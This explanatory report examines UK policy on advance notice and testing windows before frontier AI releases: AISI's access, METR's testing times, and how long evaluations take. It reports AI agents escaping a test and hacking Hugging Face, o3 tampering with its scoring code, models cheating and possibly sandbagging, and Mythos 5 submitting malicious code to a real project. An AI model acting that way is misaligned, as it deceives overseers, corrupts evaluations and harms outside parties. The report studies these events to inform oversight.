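# Advance notification duties and testing windows before a frontier AI model release in the United Kingdom

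## Why a power to demand access depends on advance notice

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, release new ones every few months, and some governments try to examine them before release. An advance notification duty legally requires a developer to tell a public authority about a coming release by a set time, so that the authority can test the model before people start to use it. Competition law has long imposed similar duties on companies planning large mergers, but the United Kingdom does not impose one on AI developers.

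The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023 that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Ministers call this work AI safety, a term the government uses to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. AISI often gets pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers examine a model before customers or the public can use it, and its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities that way. But *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

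A statutory power to demand access would do little without advance notice. An authority can only demand access to a model it knows about, and the demand only helps if it comes while the developer can still make changes.

### From training to general release

The developer begins with pre-training, which runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

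In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions, so that it answers questions, operates software and refuses certain requests. Engineers save copies of the model during this process, called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in ability and in how readily they refuse requests.

Staff often start using the model around this time. Engineers may write code with it, or the company may run it as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Outsiders usually cannot see this internal use. Many developers then offer a limited preview to chosen customers. General release follows, when anyone with an account can use the model or, for an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The order is not fixed. Companies skip the preview, overlap post-training with internal use, and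 keep changing a model after launch.

An outside test could take place at any of these points. Testers who get an early checkpoint have the most time and can form a fair idea of the model's capabilities, but the safeguards may not exist yet. The release candidate (the version the developer intends to release, with its safeguards) is much closer to what the public will get, but it exists for only a short time before launch, often when the company has already set a date. Testers in a limited preview examine a nearly finished system that some outsiders are already using. No single moment suits all of AISI's work, because its job includes both measuring capabilities and trying to break safeguards.

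An AI model can cause harm before its release. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described one case in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Because the damage came from a test rather than a customer's use, a duty that runs only from a planned public launch would have given no authority a reason to examine the test.

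### An access notice on launch day

Suppose Parliament gives AISI the power to demand access to any frontier model but does not require developers to notify it before release. A developer launches a model, and AISI learns of it from the public announcement and serves an access notice the next day. The developer complies in good faith, and takes a week to agree security terms, open accounts and switch off filters that would interfere with testing. Testing takes two weeks, and writing up the findings takes another. Everybody has obeyed the law, but the findings arrive a month after launch, when many people may be using the model and other firms may have built products on it.

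If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model after release, although none of that undoes what users did in the meantime. A developer that releases open weights cannot withdraw the model, because every downloaded copy works without the developer's help, and its owner can remove the safeguards by further training. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A test that starts on launch day is too late to inform the decision to release such a model, though it can inform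 defences elsewhere, such as warnings to hospitals or software vendors.

A little arithmetic shows why short notice is often no better than none. Let *N* be the notice period, the time between notification and the planned release. Let *a* be the time it takes to set up access, and *r* the time that testers need to report and the developer needs to act on the report. The time left for testing is then

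*T* = *N* − *a* − *r*.

As an illustration, if a developer gives 20 working days' notice, access takes 4 days, and reporting and fixes take 6, testers get 10 days with the model. If the notice is halved to 10 days, they get none, because access, reporting and fixes still take 10 days. With no notice before launch day, *N* is zero, and those 10 days all fall after release, as does any testing.

Without a formal notification duty, an authority could still learn about upcoming releases from cooperative developers, because companies publicise their launches in advance, journalists report them early, and AISI talks to the large developers regularly. But a compulsory power matters most against a developer who does not want the test, and such a developer has good reason to keep its launch date secret. The authority could instead be given a power to ask questions, and could write to every frontier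 developer each month about its plans. This could work, but it amounts to a notification duty in which the authority does the asking, and it would still have to specify how far ahead developers must disclose their plans.

### Trigger, notice period, testing window, standstill

A statute mandating testing before release would have to settle at least four separate issues, and it could settle any one of them without settling the others.

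The trigger is the event that makes notification due, such as the computing power used in training crossing a threshold, the start of internal use, or the company's decision on a release date. With an early trigger, the authority learns that a model exists but perhaps little about what it can do or when it will launch. With a late trigger, it gets better information but has less time. Some notification duties have a trigger but no period of advance warning. For example, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Because these reports come after the event, they are useful for containing damage but not for scheduling a test.

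The notice period runs from notification to the planned release date. Notice alone gives the authority only that date and time to prepare. Officials can assemble a team, reserve computing capacity, warn other departments and ask for access, but the developer complies in full just by sending the notification.

The testing window is the part of the notice period in which testers can use the model. It can be far shorter than the notice period, as the arithmetic above shows. A statute that requires thirty days' notice but does not specify when access must begin could leave testers with three days. Testers can also have a window without any legal duty, as under AISI's present arrangements, where the developer decides whether there will be a window, when it opens and which version of the model testers can use.

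A standstill is a rule that the release may not go ahead until a waiting period ends or the authority clears it. It is separate from the duties to notify and give access, and much heavier, though people who favour pre-release testing sometimes take it for granted. Without a standstill, a developer could notify on time, give full access, receive an alarming report the day before launch and launch anyway, or it could bring the launch forward and cut the test short. With a standstill but no right of access, officials would have only the developer's own account of its safety work to review during the wait. A power to halt releases without a notification duty has the same problem as launch-day notice, because officials must know about a release before they can halt it.

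In Britain, ministers and their critics have argued mainly about access and said less about time.

### The United Kingdom in December 2026

Labour came to power under Keir Starmer in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. Work on compulsory testing before launch lapsed, and Starmer left office in July 2026 with no such law in place.

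His successor, Andy Burnham, began by rearranging the departments. The main change was to merge the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent, with the business and trade department and return digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that this scattered responsibility for technology policy across government.

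A notification duty has to name a body to notify, and that body needs the authority to act on what it receives. It is hard to say which department now hosts AISI. On 30 November, the AISI web page carrying its directors' letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still described AISI as a research organisation within DSIT. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, writes on Cabinet Office paper. The Cabinet Office also issued the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, but not with DSIT's natural successor, the merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The merged department is still the likelier host, but these documents do not confirm it.

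Pressure to legislate grew through the autumn. In her September letter Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to him about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) committed to very little in his reply a week later, saying that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

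By early October Narayan sounded more sceptical. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he told an audience at the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued partly that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated English law. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to civil claims from rights holders, which is different from a prohibition. Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument would not address the problem of notice, because copyright rules of this kind apply to training inside the country, and a British user can open an account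 with a model trained in California on the day it launches.

On 12 October, in the minister's fullest statement of policy, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. He said ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" reflected a difficult few weeks in which Washington had sought to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say when AISI had received that model or how long it would have to test it before launch, so Parliament could not judge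 from the statement whether the access was early enough to matter. The measures he announced included an extended programme for finding flaws in government software, planning for incidents involving AI agents, and possible additions to the cyber bill on reporting near misses, but not a statutory power to test models.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but added that the government would not look to law alone. He pointed out that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate, at first just four people, to enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against the present arrangement as much as for it, because the 1833 Act also gave inspectors the right to enter a working mill. AISI has more than a hundred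 technical specialists, with expertise the first four inspectors lacked, but it has no right of entry.

The business committee opened its inquiry the next day. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes a session in which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them, and AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November.

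The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's central finding on access is that AISI "is not a regulator" and that, as long as companies cooperate by choice, nothing ensures that AISI will see new models before launch, that developers will report incidents, or that anyone will act if a public assessment of a model's safety conflicts with the company's own. The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework, several of which correspond to parts of a notice regime. The lack of statutory powers for model access corresponds to a missing testing window, and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment corresponds to a missing standstill, or at least a missing means of imposing one. The committee also listed insufficient controls on training and internal use, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, meaning the release of open weights.

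None of the report's ten gaps is headed as a lack of notice, and its summary gives no notice period in days or weeks. The closest is the fifth gap, the absence of safety evidence before release. If a developer had to file such evidence with an authority, the filing would also reveal that a release was coming. It would give useful notice only if the law set how long before release the filing was due. A safety case filed on the morning of the launch would meet a requirement for evidence "before release" but leave officials no time to check it.

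The committee did not expect any single measure to be enough. It proposed five overlapping approaches:

- targeted legislation for known risks;
- a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights;
- criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

It also acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction, which is a difficulty for any British statute.

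Burnham gave his answer on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had put £500 million towards a package that includes frontier AI testing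 and cyber defence.

The principle about independent experts comes closest to pre-release testing, but an inspection six months after launch would satisfy its wording. The principle about openness covers risks and incidents but does not mention release dates. The day after Burnham spoke, Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, pointed out that the government had still not confirmed any new laws, and that "Principles are not laws." For now the Prime Minister has asked the companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Developers can decline that offer or wait until two days before a launch to accept it.

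## How much time outside testers have been given before release

Few public accounts of pre-release testing give its length, and most of those that do report between one and four weeks. The clearest figures all come from tests of OpenAI models by METR, an American research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Officials and companies have mostly confirmed that AISI tested a model without disclosing when the test began.

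### The Bletchley agreement

AISI's pre-deployment access dates from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary and set no minimum number of days for testing. The following spring, Politico reported that AISI had failed to get some of the unreleased models it wanted to test.

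The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up that report in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee said it was "concerned" and that the claim, "if true", would undermine AISI's mission, but it did not establish that any developer had refused access. It asked ministers to list the models AISI had tested, its findings, and any changes that developers had made or declined to make. It also asked them to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the department whether AISI had tested all the promised models and got no reply. A full answer to the committee would have provided much of the information still missing from the public record, but the MPs did not ask how long any test had lasted.

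### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its newest models from months to days. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The report relied on eight people, whom Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes as familiar with the matter and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or outside testers. One current tester told the Financial Times, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The longer GPT-4 tests were apparently useful, because testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety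 processes (again)*.

The figures need careful interpretation because they cover both OpenAI's own staff and outside testers, and compare an unusually long test with the shortest recent ones. A shorter period could also reflect faster testing, as OpenAI argued in reply. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI pointed to the time automated tests save. The newspaper's sources, however, said testing had become less thorough as well as quicker.

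The two sides also disagreed about which version testers should get. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints while the company was still developing the model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. If so, early access gives testers more time with little downside, but otherwise they can spend weeks studying a model that the public will never use.

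### METR's accounts of its own time

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, which fits the newspaper's description.

OpenAI released two more models, o3 and o4-mini, within days of the Financial Times report. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which OpenAI published with the models to describe their capabilities and safety tests, reports that METR's work on them spanned 15 days. METR tested earlier checkpoints and saw some of OpenAI's internal results, but it still called the testing period "a relatively short time", in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had run the models only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores. A hurried test can show that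 a model has at least a certain level of capability, but it doesn't establish the upper limit. METR had reported a similar uncertainty about o1-preview in 2024, when it found no capabilities beyond those of the best public model it had evaluated but could not confidently set an upper bound.

METR also doubted how much a test of a fully trained model could establish, even with more time. In one task, o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the code that scored its answer. METR saw no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but o3's outputs would not necessarily have shown whether it was. Detecting this reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning, which a developer can withhold no matter how much time it gives testers.

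OpenAI gave METR more time and information for GPT-5, released that August, with access four weeks before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading.

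For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) reports wide access but not how many days it had. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought (the model's reasoning before it answers). METR tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of software tasks the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

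METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR wrote that their review changed none of its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It still welcomed the chance to try out such evaluations without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". The informal arrangement may well have helped METR get such deep access, but it also let OpenAI control the timetable and, to some extent, what METR could publish.

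### AISI's tests and the record as a whole

AISI's time with models is harder to establish. OpenAI gave it early access to o3 and o4-mini to test their cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards, but the system card does not give the length of that access. In April 2026 AISI published a cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI also tested Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

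In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but The Next Web's account of the statement does not say how many days the testing took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the same model by Gray Swan, a security company, using 1,810 attacks that plant harmful instructions in material an agent reads. The description does not include the test's length. In October the AI minister said that AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, but gave no dates.

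AISI did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. The Financial Times first reported this, and Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged it. The Financial Times report did not cover Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same day.

The table lists these cases. The last two rows are based on the Financial Times' anonymous sources, and the others on accounts by named organisations, officials or news outlets.

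| Model and date | Tester | Time reported | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access 1 week before release | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days of work | Earlier checkpoints, some internal results | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | AISI | No figure | Early checkpoints, launch candidates, early safeguards | OpenAI |
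| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release | Model and its reasoning, answers to a checklist | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | No figure | Enough for a cyber evaluation | The Next Web |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure | Final checkpoint, version without guardrails, raw chain of thought | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | AISI | No figure | No details | eWeek |
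| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before launch | None before launch | Stan |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | No figure | No details | Cabinet Office, in The Next Web |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan | No figure | Checkpoint with safeguards | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | AISI | No figure | No details | AI minister, in the Commons |
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's evaluators | Up to 6 months | No details | Anonymous, in City AM |
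| OpenAI models, early 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days, sometimes under a week | Checkpoints in some cases | Anonymous, in City AM |

METR's testing time grew during 2025, from a week for GPT-4.5 to 15 days for o3 and four weeks for GPT-5, whereas the Financial Times described testing times as shrinking. But three releases and one tester are too few to establish a trend, and the figures aren't directly comparable. METR counted from first access to release for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's figure for o3 is the length of time METR spent on its work.

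Weekends, reporting and fixes also reduce the time available for testing. If reporting and fixes take six working days, as in the earlier illustration, the week METR had with GPT-4.5 would leave no time for testing, because it contained only five working days. The four weeks with GPT-5 contained about 20 working days, which would leave about 14 for testing.

These cases are not a random sample, because someone who thinks a test was rushed has a reason to call a journalist, and a developer that allowed a long test has a reason to publicise it. None of the documented lengths is for a model from Anthropic, Google, Meta or a Chinese company. The table also does not show whether AISI routinely gets more or less time than METR.

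A short final window may also follow long access to earlier versions. OpenAI gave outside assessors of o3 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A team that has spent weeks on a checkpoint has its test software working and knows where the weaknesses were, so it may need only a few days to repeat the important tests on the release candidate, while a team new to the model might spend those days getting its tests to run. The length of the final window is therefore a poor guide to how well testers have examined a model unless the developer also discloses when they first got a version of it.

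### Washington asks to go first

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and distributed it through what it calls "trusted access programs" rather than to the public. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. AISI therefore could not open an account on launch day, as it can with most models.

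Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times made the broader claim that no major model had bypassed AISI before launch until then. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports, unless they were wrong or concerned less important models. The decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

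Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials saw it as falling into line with the Trump administration. Another possible explanation is an incident in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test. eWeek reported that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so not all American developers had stopped cooperating.

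On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the models launched that week. AISI could use those models as a customer once they were on sale, but it would have no time to test them before launch and might not get a version with the filters switched off.

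Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the request is better attested than most of this episode. The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that would be consistent with the policy if US agencies had finished with the model first.

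The companies had reason to take a request from Washington seriously, and after the events of June they may not have seen even a voluntary one as optional. An executive order published on 2 June provided for a voluntary preview in which the US government would see certain models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department took 18 days to lift all the controls. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

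On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change, and that it covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's report, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan's statement to the Commons the next day supports the Telegraph's account but does not give the terms of any agreement.

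Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the interval between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The White House may have made and withdrawn its request on different dates. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at 40 days from its launch to the reported reversal. The reversal permitted American companies to share models with AISI but did not require it or set how many days before launch it should happen.

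### Access that depends on consent

Commentators drew different lessons from AISI's loss of Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In his view, any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". Both could be right, but McBride's argument poses the harder problem for supporters of a UK law, because an Act of Parliament binds the developer and not the US government. The Next Web, which collected these reactions, also gave the case for patience, which is that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and the October reversal lends that some support.

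The episode shows that AISI's access depends on at least two decisions that Britain does not control, the developer's and Washington's. AISI lost its pre-release testing window for a major model without anyone breaking a law, and the public learned of it from a newspaper about a week after launch. The government regained access by lobbying, but could lose it again as it did before. According to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, senior officials admitted to MPs two days after the reported reversal that the government had not decided how or when to act on AI safety.

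A rule that US agencies go first could also use up British testing time without anyone refusing access. Let *u* be the time that US agencies spend with a model before the developer may share it. The time left for British testers is then

*T* = *N* − *u* − *a* − *r*,

with the other terms as before. In the earlier example of 20 working days' notice, testers had 10 days with the model. A 10-day American review would reduce that to zero if the launch date stayed the same. The developer could avoid this by giving both governments the model on the same day, or by delaying the launch.

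## How long a pre-release evaluation takes

Ten working days with a model is enough for some tests but far too short for others. The most useful public timings come from AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 post on three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which add manual work and some attacks by experts, take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests take several weeks. AISI planned to start with the light tests and move up only if the results were surprising or worrying.

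AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so they describe how it intended to test, not how it had tested. They also predate agents that can work on one task for hours. They leave out several steps that take up part of the notice period, including the contract, the developer's reply and any fixes.

### From contract to retest

Testers and the developer first agree who may see the model, how testers will store their results and what they may publish. Organisations that have never worked together could easily spend weeks on this, while partners with a standing agreement might add a new model to it in a day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contract templates, to save drafting terms from scratch, and a dedicated contact at the company. The paper is about evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like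 access, but both ideas would also help testers who connect from outside. AISI prepares much of its security in advance. It limits access to named groups of staff and uses code names for each main developer and each pre-release test.

The testers then need accounts, generous usage limits and, ideally, a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* wrote that after the initial set-up, giving access is "a button you click". According to the same discussion, one obstacle was that Anthropic and METR were both growing quickly and the people responsible for the arrangement kept changing.

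Evaluations usually start with automated question sets. The model answers hundreds or thousands of questions, and a second model grades the answers using a marking guide written by experts. AISI estimates that tests of this kind take a few days.

Long agent tasks are slower. The testers give the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as breaking into a simulated network. METR's (2026) suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns on a task and each turn lasts 30 seconds. One run then takes a little over eight hours. Running 100 such tasks ten times each makes 1,000 runs, which would take about a week if the testers could run 50 at once.

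Experts also red-team the model, meaning they try to defeat its safeguards. Limited red-teaming falls in AISI's one-to-two-week tier, and extensive red-teaming in its several-week tier. AISI noted that experts usually test each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort.

In a study with human participants, some attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools, such as internet search. The difference between the groups shows how much the model would help a real attacker, which a question set can only suggest. These studies belong to AISI's slowest tier, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every area of concern.

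Analysis can take longer than people expect. In 2025 AISI analysed almost 6,400 transcripts of agents from recent testing exercises, because average pass rates did not explain how or why the agents failed. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 133 eight-hour days to read them all. AI systems can do much of the reading, but someone has to check their work. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI over six days, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues.

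The result can also depend on the analysis. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate depended on how it scored cheating. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave another estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Replacing the lost data would have meant closing the loopholes and running those tasks again.

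The developer then needs time before the launch to read the findings, challenge errors and decide what to do, though the public report can come out afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks companies to disclose how long their safety teams had to consider results before deployment. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management.

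How long the last step takes depends on what the testers found. A developer might tighten a filter in a day, but training a model to resist a new type of attack could take weeks. Testers then have to repeat the attack that worked, try variations on it, and check that the fix has not weakened something else.

### Where more people and computers help

More computing power speeds up any test made up of many separate runs. In the example of 1,000 agent runs, testers who could run all of them at once would finish in about eight hours instead of a week. They could not finish sooner, because each turn in a run depends on the one before. If they then found a bug in the test, they would need another eight hours to repeat it.

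Expert work follows a similar pattern. Let *s* be the time that nobody can divide, such as a shared briefing, *w* the total person-days of work that the team can divide, and *k* the number of experts. The step takes

*t* = *s* + *w*/*k*.

If an evaluation requires a two-day briefing and 40 person-days of attacks, four experts would need 12 days, eight would need 7, and forty would need 3. In practice, adding experts would save less time than this, because experts learn from one another's discoveries and use partly successful attacks to decide what to try the next day. A government may also struggle to find forty people with both the right knowledge of biology and a security clearance.

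Studies with people are harder to shorten. If participants need two weeks to learn and carry out a laboratory procedure, recruiting ten times as many makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the study. Researchers can save time by designing the study and recruiting participants before they have the model. The time needed for negotiations and the developer's internal decisions also depends more on preparation than on the number of testers.

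Money seems a smaller obstacle than time for individual runs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, long runs cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the 1,000 runs in the example would cost about $10,000. The total grows quickly with more tasks, repeats and models, but remains small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

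### Elicitation and the rushed test

A model's first attempt at a task is often a poor guide to what it can do, so testers use elicitation to draw out its full ability. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and other properties, so that testers can measure the full range the model is likely to reach.

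Testers may rewrite the prompt so that the model breaks a problem into parts, give the model internet access, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They may also build a scaffold that makes the model check and revise its work, or set several copies to criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. AISI describes this work as "part science, part craft", and methods that suit one model often transfer badly to the next, so testers cannot finish the work before they get the model.

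A rushed test tends to understate ability because success and failure are not equally informative. If a model completes a simulated attack once, it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tool. Suppose they try *m* methods and get scores *x*₁ to *x*ₘ. Their best estimate of what the model can do is

*C* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ).

Trying another method can only raise this figure or leave it unchanged, and an attacker can keep trying for months after release.

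The same problem arises when testers limit how much work a model may do. AISI measures this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no obvious point at which to stop raising it.

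AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extended the work to other subjects and found a larger effect on estimates of how long a task a model can handle. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models finished AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only with a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An official who saw only the low-budget results could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger was a year or two away.

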